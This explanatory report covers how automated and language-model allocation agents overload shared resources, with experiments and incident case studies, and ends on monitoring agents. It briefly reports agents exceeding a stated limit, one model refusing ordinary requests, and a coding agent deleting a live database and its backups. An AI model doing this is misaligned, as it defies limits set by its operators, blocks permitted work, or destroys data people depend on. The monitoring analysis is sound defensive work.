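If every agent that loses its usual carrier switches to the same backup, together they overload it, even though each agent's choice is sensible on its own. This can happen even when the agents have correct data and good targets. The choice works only if few others make it, and the agents decide at the same time without knowing what the others will do.

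### The El Farol problem

The economist W. Brian Arthur described this situation in 1994, using the example of El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant until it gets crowded. In the general version, N agents decide in each round whether to use a resource that can serve C of them, and they overload it if more than C choose to use it. Any forecast that all the agents share turns out to be wrong because they all act on it. For example, if everyone expects the bar to be empty, everyone goes and fills it.

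Suppose three electric trucks share one charger, and the fuse blows if two plug in at once (an invented example). Each truck has its own agent, and the agents can't communicate. One simple policy is for each to plug in at random with probability C/N, here one third, so that on average exactly one truck does. The chances are then:

no truck plugs in = (2/3)³ = 8/27

exactly one plugs in = 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27

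overload = 1 − 8/27 − 12/27 = 7/27, or 25.9%

If four trucks share two chargers and each truck independently plugs in with probability one half, there are 16 equally likely outcomes. Three trucks plug in at once in four of these outcomes, and all four do in one, so the probability of overload is 5/16, or 31.25%.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses these rates as a baseline for language models. A company that feared blown fuses more than idle chargers could choose a lower probability of plugging in. If each of the three trucks plugged in 20% of the time, the overload rate would fall to about 10%, but the charger would be idle in 51% of rounds instead of 30%.

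### What happens when agents decide alike

Random draws work tolerably well because they are independent, so one truck's decision to plug in is often offset by another's decision to wait. Agents that reason alike lose this benefit. Mori and Johnson derive the effect on total demand:

variance of total demand = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r]

Here p is the probability that an agent uses the resource, and r is the correlation between two agents' decisions, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same.

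Suppose 100 trucks share 60 chargers and each truck needs one in half of all rounds, so 50 need one on average. If r, the correlation between any two trucks' demand, is 0, the standard deviation is 5 trucks, and by the normal approximation demand exceeds 60 in about 2% of rounds. If r is 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 16.5 trucks, and demand exceeds 60 in about 27% of rounds. A correlation that small would be hard to notice by watching any two trucks.

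A larger site would not help much if the trucks' decisions were correlated. With 1,000 trucks, 600 chargers and an r of 0.1, overloads would still occur in about 26% of rounds. They would almost never occur if the trucks were independent, because the random differences would cancel out.

The formula describes swings around an average, but agents can also overload a resource because their average demand is too high. If the agents of the three trucks each plugged in 90% of the time, independently of one another, they would blow the fuse in 97% of rounds, and a supervisor who checked only for correlation would miss the problem.

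### Do more capable models share better?

Mori and Johnson tested this in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four language-model agents sharing a resource that had room for one or two. The agents could see how many had used the resource in recent rounds but could not talk to each other. An agent gained a point if it used the resource when there was room or stayed away when there was not, and otherwise lost a point.

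When four agents shared a resource that could serve two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds. The smaller models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8%. If each agent had flipped a coin to decide whether to use the resource, the expected rate would have been 31.25%.

Mori and Johnson warn that the comparison between larger and smaller models is not fully controlled, because the runs also differed in how they added randomness and in the "personality" that each agent's prompt described. Personality had a large effect. When three agents shared one unit, a group told to be cautious overloaded it in 25% of rounds, compared with 70% for contrarians, 81% for trend-followers and 89% for optimists.

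Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% overload rate. They sorted the agents by behaviour and placed 19 of the 20 from their four-agent experiments with large models in the most successful category. Agents in that category took part in an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. With four agents and an overload rate of 72.5%, the average agent must take part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. This discrepancy needs explaining unless the two figures come from different runs.

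Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to similar reasoning, which makes the agents act together. This does not fit the groups of three, where the agents' decisions were no more correlated than those of the coin-flippers run for comparison. The optimists asked for the resource about 90% of the time. Part of the excess also comes from the scoring. With three agents and one unit, agents that choose at random and independently earn the most points by asking half the time, which causes an overload in 50% of rounds. The scoring does not explain the excess in the groups of four, where asking half the time earns the most points and keeps average demand equal to capacity.

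About a quarter of the agents failed in the opposite way, asking for the resource so rarely that their longest waits averaged 73.5 rounds, and three went 100 rounds without ever getting it. An alarm that reacts to overloads would not detect a truck that had stopped charging.

A follow-up paper, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), examines when sophistication helps. Seven agents shared a resource with a capacity of one to six. They ran on small language models, such as GPT-2, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model predicted the next round's demand from past figures, and a program turned the prediction into a probability of using the resource. In the simplest population, each agent used the resource at random with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents. The more sophisticated populations combined different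 models, adapted after wins and losses, and in one version formed groups.

The simplest population had the fewest overloads when capacity was below about half the number of agents. Above that point, the sophisticated populations did better and had almost none. The agents that formed groups avoided overloads partly by leaving capacity unused, because they kept asking for three or four units even when more were available. The random population's average demand always equaled the capacity, so it overloaded in about a third of rounds whether the capacity was two or five.

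"Sophistication" in this experiment means variety, learning and grouping, so the result doesn't show whether a larger model shares worse than a smaller one. A manager can still calculate in advance whether a system falls in the range where sophisticated agents did harm. Seven cars with two charging points are in that range, but seven cars with five are not. Johnson argues that a handful of small models is realistic for devices that must decide without an internet connection, but that setup differs from a warehouse with hundreds of robots and a fast network.

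### When asking for too much pays

An agent in the El Farol problem has a reason to stay away from a crowded resource. Other rules for sharing reward agents for making things worse. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents share a server with 20 teraflops of computing power. Each agent did a different job, such as making images or writing code, and could request between 2 and 8 teraflops per round. If the requests exceeded 20 in total, the server cut every allocation:

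amount received = amount requested × (20 / total requested)²

If all five agents ask for 4 units of the server's power, each gets 4, but if they all ask for 8, each gets only 2 and half the server's power is lost. An agent that cares only about its own work still always does best by asking for 8. For example, if the other four ask for 4 each, an agent that asks for 8 gets 5.6, and the others get 2.8 each.

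The test compared three prompts. One ranked the agents' own work first, another ranked the server's limit first, and a third gave both goals without ranking them. The second and third reduced the overload, but none eliminated it, even though the agents received a report of the requests and cuts after every round. Each version ran for only five rounds, with three repetitions, so the exact figures mean little. Still, agents explicitly told to put the limit first exceeded it, which is discouraging because most companies would probably try such a prompt first.

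### Crowding one server while another stands idle

Groups of agents can leave some capacity unused and overload the rest in the same round. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B could process two. Server A had failed and recovered, but the agents' shared status report was two rounds old and still listed it as down.

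In one test with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, no agent tried A in any of 1,152 decisions unless its instructions explained that A might recover. A 69-word explanation, combined with a more detailed status report, raised the share of agents trying A to 58% for Luna and 99% for Haiku.

The next difficulty came once the agents had evidence that A was working. With nine jobs left and one round to go, the two servers could finish eight:

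jobs finished = min(requests to A, 6) + min(requests to B, 2)

Ezaki and colleagues showed all nine agents a record of a successful request at server A. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 then sent nearly every request there. They finished about six jobs per group, while A turned away three requests and server B went unused. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake, sending two thirds of its requests to B, the smaller server, and finished 4.88 jobs per group. Telling Luna and Haiku how many agents were competing did not solve the problem.

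Feedback could also make a group swing from one server to the other. In a version where A never failed, the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 Luna agents chose A, the ten it rejected all switched to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. The jobs finished sooner when the agents could not see those counts.

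The most informative test gave each agent a random number and no instruction about how to use it. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one, with the same set of numbers used overall. Sol chose server A 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 times with different ones, but its groups finished an average of 5.12 jobs with a shared number and 7.25 with different ones. For Gemini, the averages were 5.50 and 7.25. This is much better evidence than the El Farol runs that correlation does harm, because each server's share of the choices stayed almost the same and only the similarity of choices within each group changed.

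These models were current in late 2026, and Sol and Opus reasoned before answering, so the problem is not limited to old models or ones that answer without reasoning. Sending everything to A lost nothing when only six jobs remained or when the agents had a second round. A depot that can try again the next day therefore risks little from this kind of crowding, unlike one where the overload blows a fuse.

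### Identical rules in Virginia, July 2024

Conventional automation has already caused a large failure of this kind, although demand fell instead of surging. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load in Virginia disconnected from the grid almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, reviewed the event in January 2025.

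A protective device failed on a 230-kilovolt line. As automatic equipment tried several times to put the line back into service, six faults occurred in 82 seconds, each with a brief dip in voltage. The data centres have backup power to protect their computers from such dips. According to NERC, a typical control scheme counted the dips and, after three within a minute, moved the site to backup power until someone switched it back by hand. The loss of so much demand raised frequency and voltage on the grid. Operators had to bring the voltage down, but the disturbance did not become a blackout.

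Each data centre's rule was reasonable, since repeated dips suggest that the supply is unreliable. Grid operators had planned for the loss of a large power station but not for so many customers disconnecting at once. Records from ordinary days would not have warned them, because the data centres' demand might be nearly uncorrelated for years and then change together when a single event reaches all of them. A company that measures r from its agents' past decisions can miss the same risk, so it needs to test how the agents respond to a shared shock, such as a false stock report or a sudden price change.

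In September 2025, NERC issued an alert recommending that utilities study large loads more carefully before connecting them and while operating them. Recipients had to respond, but they did not have to follow the recommendations.

### Relying on one model

Companies that use the same language model face a similar danger to data centres with the same control scheme. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Gradient Institute in Australia, calls this "monoculture collapse". Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, so a second agent that checks the first may agree with its mistake. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from conformity, in which agents talk each other into an error, since agents with a common weakness can fail together without communicating.

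Buying models from several suppliers only partly solves the problem. Reid and colleagues point out that different models often have similar designs, overlapping training data and similar training methods. They suggest measuring how far the agents' answers differ, but warn that two agents can express the same idea in different words. For agents that order goods or book trucks, comparing the orders and bookings is safer than comparing the reasons the agents give. The guidance is for a single organisation that controls all its agents, and its examples are invented, so it identifies the risk but doesn't show how common it is.

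The server experiment gives a rough test of whether mixing models helps. Mixing Luna, Sol, Haiku and Opus would not have helped, because all four crowded onto A, although they come from two companies. Gemini tended to choose B. If six Sol agents and three Gemini agents had made the same choices as they did in separate groups, they would have finished about 7.7 jobs on average, more than either model alone. But that mixture works only because Gemini's bias happens to suit B's capacity. Mixing models helps when they differ on the decision at hand, and a buyer can't tell from brand names whether they do.

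### Comparing the remedies

Ezaki and colleagues' final round had nine jobs and room for eight, and it allows a direct comparison. The calculated rows are based on the assumptions that agents choose independently and that a central allocator knows both servers' capacities.

| How the nine agents choose | Average jobs finished | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sol, one shared random number | 5.12 | Measured |
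| Sol, no random number | 6.00 | Measured |
| Sol, a different random number for each agent | 7.25 | Measured |
| Random choice, with a 74% chance of A | 7.40 | Calculated |
| Six Sol and three Gemini agents | about 7.7 | Calculated |
| Central allocator | 8.00 | Calculated |

A *central allocator* does best because it can send six jobs to A, two to B and hold the last one. Ezaki and colleagues proposed one but did not test it. It is the remedy that depends most on good data. An allocator that relied on the old status report would use only B and finish two jobs. Every agent would then follow the same error, as AWS's servers did when one bad plan removed DynamoDB's address. Companies that compete for the same docks or trucks may not accept a common allocator.

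Quotas need less information. In the test with five agents, a limit of 4 teraflops each would have ended the cuts regardless of the agents' prompts. But an agent with little to do wastes its share while another runs short.

*Prices* can move capacity to the agent that needs it most, but they need careful design. Huang, Jiang and colleagues had three agents compete for cheap hours on one graphics processor. An agent that finished a stage of its work could move another to the front of the queue. When promoting another agent was free, two agents tended to promote each other until both had finished and the third had nothing. An $80 fee weakened the alliance. The alliance did less harm than it appears, because under ordinary queueing none of the three could have afforded to finish.

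A price that everyone sees can also recreate the overload. If electricity gets cheaper at 2 a.m., the incentive is to charge all 100 trucks then. Selling a limited number of charging slots avoids this by capping how many trucks can charge at once.

*Deliberate randomness* needs no communication and works best in large groups, where independent choices tend to cancel out. Ordinary code should make the random draw. Mori and Johnson found that decisions stayed more varied when a program flipped some of them at random than when the only randomness came from the way the model picks its words. In the server experiment, Haiku ignored its random numbers, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained one. Mori and Johnson suggest letting the model choose the probability and a program make the draw, so that agents still use the model's judgement of how busy the site is but don't all act on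 it in the same way.

Even then, an agent that ignores the random draw and always plugs in its truck will charge more often than the rest, so random draws work only among agents that one company controls or that a charger can refuse. A company that controls all its trucks could schedule them instead, so random draws are most useful to it when the trucks lose contact with the scheduler and have to decide for themselves.

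## How schedules for crews, vehicles and plants break down

Crews, vehicles and parts are position-dependent resources, meaning that each is useful only in the right place at the right time. An airline can't use a pilot who is in Tampa for a flight leaving Denver, however many pilots it has in total.

Suppose a driver is due to take one load from Leeds to Hull in the morning and another from Hull to York in the afternoon. The dispatch agent mistakenly sends the driver to Manchester, so both loads are left without a driver. The agent can reassign a driver from another route, but then that driver's own afternoon load has no one to carry it. A spare driver in Glasgow can't reach Hull in time. Limits on working hours make recovery harder, because a driver who has waited six hours at the wrong depot may reach the right one with no legal driving time left.

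Airlines provide the best evidence of how such errors spread. Fleurquin, Ramasco and Eguiluz (2013), in *Systemic delay propagation in the US airport network*, built a model that reproduces how delays spread in American flight data. The most important internal factor was the need for flights to wait for connecting passengers or crew. They also found a real risk of delays spreading through the whole system under normal conditions.

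Timetables contain slack to absorb delays. *Integrating Delay-Absorption Capability into Flight Departure Delay Prediction* (2025) distinguishes extra minutes in the planned flight time from extra minutes on the ground between flights. According to *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024), a simple model of delays has a critical amount of slack. Delays die out when slack is above this amount, but set off avalanches of every size when slack is close to it. A manager who trims slack locally to save money may push the whole network towards that point without knowing it.

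### A backlog that grows by itself

The speed of replanning has a tipping point too. Suppose weather, sickness and breakdowns disrupt 20 of an airline's crew assignments an hour, and its planners can repair 25 (the numbers are invented). With five repairs an hour to spare, they would clear a backlog of 15 in three hours. But a missing crew delays an aircraft, and the next crew then waits for that aircraft. Say each unrepaired assignment causes 0.2 new disruptions an hour, or one every five hours:

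growth of the backlog per hour = 20 + 0.2 × backlog − 25

At a backlog of 25, these knock-on disruptions use up all five spare repairs. Below 25 the backlog shrinks, and above 25 it grows by itself, much as retries keep an overloaded server busy. For other numbers:

tipping point = (repairs per hour − outside disruptions per hour) / knock-on disruptions per hour from each unrepaired assignment

The gap between the backlog and the tipping point doubles about every three and a half hours:

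backlog after t hours = 25 + (starting backlog − 25) × e^(0.2t)

| Starting backlog | After 4 hours | After 8 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| 26 | 27 | 30 | 36 |
| 40 | 58 | 99 | 190 |

A backlog of 24 will clear and one of 26 won't, but a manager could hardly tell them apart for the first few hours.

An agent with the wrong crew locations can start the day above the tipping point. Suppose it assigns the morning's crews from a list made the evening before, and 40 of those crews got stuck in other cities overnight. Its records show a crew for every flight and no backlog, but the real backlog is 40 and will reach 99 within eight hours even without further disruption.

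Repairs also fail when a crew isn't where the list puts it. If one repair in ten fails for this reason, the planners complete only 22.5 an hour and the tipping point falls to 12.5. If one in five fails, they complete 20 an hour, which only matches the rate of outside disruptions, so any backlog will grow.

Speed helps a great deal when the data are good. An agent that made 100 correct repairs an hour would raise the tipping point to 400. Even if half its repairs failed, the tipping point would be 150, far better than the human planners manage, but if four fifths failed, it would again be zero. The model leaves out the further harm a failed repair may do by sending a crew even further from where the airline needs it.

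The model also assumes that knock-on disruptions continue at the same rate all day. But a broken assignment at six in the morning can disrupt more later flights than one at ten at night, and planners can catch up during a quiet night.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Between 21 December 2022 and 2 January 2023, Southwest Airlines cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights. This affected over two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023). The software involved was conventional, and people were working with it throughout.

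A winter storm disrupted Southwest's flights on 21 December, and by the 24th the disruption had become a crew-scheduling problem, according to *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, the Senate testimony of its chief operating officer (Watterson, 2023). Southwest cancelled almost all its flights at Denver from the evening of the 21st to the morning of the 23rd, and at Chicago Midway from midday on the 22nd to the end of the 23rd. A quarter of its flight crews start and finish their work at these two airports, usually flying three-day assignments across the country. A crew that couldn't leave Denver on the 22nd therefore also left flights in other cities without a crew on the following days.

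As the storm moved east, communication between the operations centre and the crew schedulers deteriorated. Southwest normally cancels flights in batches well ahead of time, but now it was cancelling them repeatedly and close to departure. Every cancellation changed the crews' schedules, and the schedulers fell behind on recording the changes. Without updated schedules, the software could not assign crews to flights that had none.

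A program can keep running while its answers become useless. Watterson stresses that Southwest's crew software never stopped working, which may be true, but the airline's chief executive, Bob Jordan, said that "it was having to solve problems that were already in the past". The pilots' union quotes him in its testimony (Murray, 2023, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*).

Murray, the union's president, says a program called the Baker rearranged aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews. Another program, SkySolver, then looked for pilots and flight attendants separately, and its solutions could contradict the Baker's plan. The systems assigned crew members wrongly or lost track of them, so schedulers had to find them by hand. Crews waited on hold for hours to report where they were, and the jammed phone lines slowed the schedulers further. This is worse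 than in the model, where planners keep repairing 25 assignments an hour however long the backlog gets.

Southwest had plenty of pilots. The union counted between 1,000 and 2,500 a day travelling as passengers to their next assignment, and said nearly all cancelled flights had a captain and first officer when Southwest cancelled them. The union has an interest in blaming management, but the two sides largely agree on staffing. Watterson told the Senate that the airline had more employees per aircraft than ever before.

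On 26 December, Southwest decided to cancel two thirds of its flights for the next three days to move crews and aircraft to the right places. It returned to a full schedule on the 30th with few problems. In the model, if the cut reduced both outside and knock-on disruptions by two thirds, the tipping point would rise from 25 unrepaired assignments to 275, which may explain why such a drastic cut can work. Murray objects that the cut ignored where crews were due to be and separated more of them from their aircraft. During the breakdown, Southwest also flew 517 empty planes to realign its aircraft and crews, some of them on routes it had cancelled for passengers. The cut may well have made the breakdown worse at first and still been the quickest way to end it.

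The software contributed to the breakdown by planning aircraft with little regard for crews and relying on schedules that nobody had updated. Managers planned for milder weather than came, and they let cancellations pile up close to departure. They had already had a warning in October 2021, when a similar breakdown after thunderstorms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations. According to Murray, other airlines used the same crew tool during the December storm without trouble, so the tool alone does not explain the breakdown. Adding people just to watch the screens would not have helped either, because the staff could see that the operation was failing but couldn't repair it as fast as it broke.

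Southwest later arranged for extra staff to help at the first sign of a backlog and improved a dashboard that warns when operations approach set thresholds. Both measures make sense in a system with a tipping point, because a small backlog is much easier to clear than a large one.

The U.S. Department of Transportation imposed the $140 million penalty on Southwest for poor customer service, including an overwhelmed call centre, late notices of cancellations and late or improper refunds. It closed its investigation into unrealistic scheduling without deciding whether Southwest had done anything wrong. Southwest agreed to the penalty as a settlement but denies breaking the law. It had to pay $35 million in cash, and the rest was credited for compensation to passengers.

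In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) replaced the last $11 million Southwest owed in cash with a credit for spending on its operations centre. Southwest had put $112.4 million into the centre, partly for software that helps aircraft and crews recover after a disruption. The airline ranked third of ten for both punctuality and completed flights in the first nine months of 2025, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. The department attributes this improvement to the investment. It may be right, but rankings based mostly on ordinary days are weak evidence of how well the software would work during another mass cancellation.

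### Toyota's Japanese plants, August 2023

A factory's schedule can fail because the system that makes the assignments stops, even if no assignment was wrong. In late August 2023, Toyota halted 28 assembly lines at 14 plants in Japan because the servers that process parts orders were not working, according to Tom's Hardware's *Toyota Shut Down 14 Factories Due to 'Insufficient Disk Space'*.

Toyota traced the failure to regular maintenance on 27 August and said it was not a cyberattack. The database ran out of disk space while accumulated data was being deleted and organised, and the system stopped. The backup ran on the same system and failed in a similar way, so Toyota could not switch to it. Engineers moved the data to a larger server on 29 August, and the plants resumed the next day.

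The server and its backup stopped because of a shortage of disk space, which makes this a common-cause failure. The cascade came afterwards, when the plants lost their supply of parts orders. An assembly line needs particular parts at particular moments, so a large stock of doors can't keep it running without brakes. Toyota is also famous for keeping few parts in stock between stages.

The automation stopped giving orders rather than giving bad ones. People had planned the maintenance and chosen to run the backup on the same system. Running it on a separate machine would not always have been enough. *Forget about hackers*, Goldstuck's column about travel technology, reports that Britain's air traffic system shut down in the same month because a flight plan contained two places with the same code. The backup received the same flight plan and shut down too.

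Toyota's plants were working again a day after the repair, while Southwest needed days to reposition its crews after the weather improved. The plants probably recovered faster because unfinished cars stay on the line when a plant stops, so most things are still where the schedule needs them when production resumes.

### The robot fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse, July 2021

At Ocado's warehouse in Erith, in south-east London, robots travel on top of a grid to collect groceries for online orders. On 16 July 2021 three of them collided and started a fire, but nobody was hurt. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) puts the damage at less than 1% of the grid. The Grocer reports that about 800 staff left the building and 100 firefighters attended.

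Although the fire was small, Ocado Group's *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021) estimates that the company lost about 300,000 orders over the next seven weeks, slightly fewer than the whole business handles in a normal week. Revenue in those weeks was 19% lower than a year earlier, compared with 1.8% lower before the fire. Ocado expected a net cost of about £10 million.

The robots caused the fire, but Ocado did not explain in either statement why they collided. The cause may have been a bad routing decision or a mechanical fault. Staff and firefighters contained the damage, and Ocado sent some orders to its other warehouses. The site was filling orders again within a week, but Ocado had chosen to add temporary safety measures and did not expect to restore full capacity until the end of November. Part of the lost capacity therefore came from Ocado's own caution, which was reasonable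 after a fire.

The overload did not spread as it did among the parcel hubs. Ocado was increasing capacity at two other warehouses and opening two new ones, which helped replace the capacity lost at Erith. It also offered new customers fewer delivery slots, which kept orders within the remaining capacity.

### AI dispatchers and the ground stop of November 2026

There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI dispatcher caused a breakdown like Southwest's, although companies may not have reported smaller breakdowns. The nearest candidate is not such a case. On 10 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put an AI tool named SMART into use across the United States, and three days later the agency halted departures nationwide for more than four hours.

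iAfrica's *FAA’s New AI Air Traffic Tool Faces Scrutiny After US Ground Stop* reports that officials and the developer, Air Space Intelligence, deny any connection. SMART predicts congestion and suggests other routes, which a team of specialists reviews before air traffic controllers receive them. It is not an allocation agent, because people decide whether to follow its advice. The developer's denial alone would be weak evidence, but officials have given a different cause. Cartwright (2026), in *FAA Ground Stop*, reports that the fault emerged while a contractor was replacing old copper telecommunications lines with fibre. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that overloaded routers had begun to send inconsistent information. The investigation was still under way.

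Conventional network equipment therefore appears to have failed, and people at the FAA chose to stop departures as a precaution. Unlike Toyota's plants, the airlines could not resume where they stopped. According to Chicago Crusader's *Flights resume after four-hour nationwide shutdown* (2026), the halt and hundreds of diversions left aircraft and crews in the wrong cities, and many crews were close to their legal limit on working hours. According to the flight-tracking site FlightAware, cited by Cartwright, airlines cancelled more than 1,400 flights to, from or within the country on the Sunday, two days after the FAA reopened the airspace.

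When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024, Delta took days longer to recover than its main American competitors, according to Goldstuck. An AI dispatcher could shorten such a recovery by trying thousands of crew and aircraft combinations, but it would first need data on where the crews were.

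## How late detection enlarges the damage, and how an agent is stopped

At Southwest, staff could see that the operation was failing. An allocation agent can also make bad decisions all night while everyone believes it is working, and the cost then depends mostly on how long it runs:

direct loss = decisions per minute × share wrong × cost of each wrong decision × minutes until someone stops the agent

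Suppose a freight company's agent makes 40 decisions a minute, 2% of them are wrong, and each wrong one costs $50 (the numbers are invented). The errors cost the company $40 a minute. The total loss is $400 if someone stops the agent after ten minutes, and $19,200 if it runs until the end of an eight-hour night shift.

The minutes in the formula include both the detection delay and the time it takes someone to work out which system is at fault and turn it off. In the AWS outage of October 2025, stopping the harmful failover took twice as long as noticing the problem.

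The direct loss grows by the same amount every hour, but damage that spreads grows faster. If the number of affected sites doubles every hour, one site becomes 256 in eight hours. Stopping the agent after seven hours instead of eight would prevent an eighth of the direct loss but spare half of the sites. The doubling can't continue forever in a real network, and in one with 50 sites, every site would be affected in under six hours.

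### Knight Capital, August 2012

The best documented case of an automated allocator running out of control is that of Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a conventional program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and chose where to send them. The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

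In late July 2012, Knight installed new code in SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers that ran SMARS, and Knight did not require a second person to check the installation. On that server, the setting still started Power Peg.

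Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. The move left Power Peg without a working stopping condition.

When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, SMARS began turning 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, and it made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions, an average of more than $10 million a minute. Other investors were also affected, as Knight's trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks while their prices moved by more than 10%.

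Starting at 8:01, before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails could have warned Knight, but it had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades happened and could not block an order. It sent no alerts, did not display the limits people were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in the first second.

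Engineers made the problem worse when they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, because those servers then began running Power Peg as well. The new code was a natural suspect, since Knight had just installed it. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market, so the router kept trading while the engineers looked for the cause.

The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset capital limit or appears to be a mistake, such as a duplicate. Knight violated this requirement, along with the rule's requirements for written controls and regular reviews. Its reviewers had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the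 first the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. That comparison would have shown the fault almost immediately. The same check would work in a warehouse, although an agent there will rarely lose money as fast as Knight did.

### Why monitors miss bad allocations

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 incidents from two public databases. In 152 of them, nobody noticed an error before it affected later steps or other people. In another category of 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no time to prevent the harm, and in 54 of those the agent had high autonomy. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts reflect reported incidents, not how often agents fail. Many of the incidents involve chatbots, which don't allocate resources.

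A bad allocation is easy to miss because the agent usually has permission to make it. In one incident, a coding agent used an access token intended for managing domain names to delete a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The token allowed deletion, so a monitor that looked only for forbidden actions would not have flagged it. The same monitor would miss an order for 800 cases of detergent if the agent were allowed to order detergent.

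The harm may also appear long after the decision. Suppose an agent orders every day and goods take 14 days to arrive. A manager who watches the shelves will learn of a wrong order two weeks late, when the first wrong delivery arrives. By that morning the agent has sent 14 wrong orders, and stopping it still leaves 13 deliveries on the way unless the supplier agrees to cancel them.

Monitors that react sooner can produce too many alerts. The freight company's agent makes 57,600 decisions a day. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, staff receive about 564 false alerts a day, and checking each for two minutes takes almost 19 hours. They will soon stop acting on the alerts, just as Knight's staff did not act on the emails.

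A monitor can also depend on the thing that has failed. Knight's tool slowed under the trades it was supposed to track, and FirstEnergy's alarms failed in 2003 when its operators needed them. In the detergent warehouse, a monitor that uses the same faulty stock record as the agent would approve the 800-case order, because the record shows empty shelves. The monitor needs a separate source of data, such as sales at the till or a camera over the aisle.

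### Automated monitors and early signals

People can't review 40 decisions a minute, so the first check has to be automatic. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, calls this real-time failure detection in its paper *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. The software tracks an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or alerts a person. The need for it depends on the stakes, whether the action is reversible, and the agent's abilities, such as memory and a free choice of tools. Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, so a company has reason to save it for the riskiest work.

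The framework is useful, but it gives "performs scheduling tasks" as an example of low-stakes work. That is fair for scheduling office meetings but not airline crews, as Southwest's breakdown showed. The stakes of an allocation depend on what else relies on the resource, so a company should rate them by tracing those dependencies rather than by the type of task.

The earliest signals come from the agent's own actions, since a monitor can measure them before the results arrive.

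| Signal | Fault it could reveal | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Order size compared with normal | A scanner fault has set the stock count to zero | A holiday promotion |
| Share of a site's capacity moved in an hour | All of a closed hub's parcels are going to one neighbour | A planned closure |
| Decisions reversed per hour | Agents are swinging between two servers | Fast-changing weather |
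| Actions sent per request received | A router keeps trading after filling the order | One large order split into many |
| Attempts per completed job | Retries are keeping a server overloaded | A brief network fault |
| Age of the data behind a decision | The agent is using last night's crew list | A quiet night with no changes |

A limit on each order will miss small errors that persist. If the detergent agent normally orders 350 cases a week and starts ordering 385, no order comes near a limit of 700. But a running total of the excess reaches 140 cases after four weeks and 350 after ten, while ordinary ups and downs in orders mostly cancel out in the total. Setting the alarm at 140 instead of 350 catches the error sooner but causes more false alarms.

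Since every signal has harmless explanations, the response should match the strength of the evidence. The monitor can hold one odd order for a few minutes with little disruption, but shutting down the whole agent is a much bigger step. Monitors that intervene can also cause failures, as AWS's health checks did when they removed working machines from service.

### Blaming the right system: the outages of November 2026

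Knight's engineers made their problem worse by blaming the wrong code. Outsiders can easily make the same mistake, as the public response to a series of American outages in November 2026 showed. Microsoft's email service failed on the 12th, and the FAA's ground stop followed on the 13th. Several banks and United Airlines had problems on the 16th, and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) failed soon afterwards.

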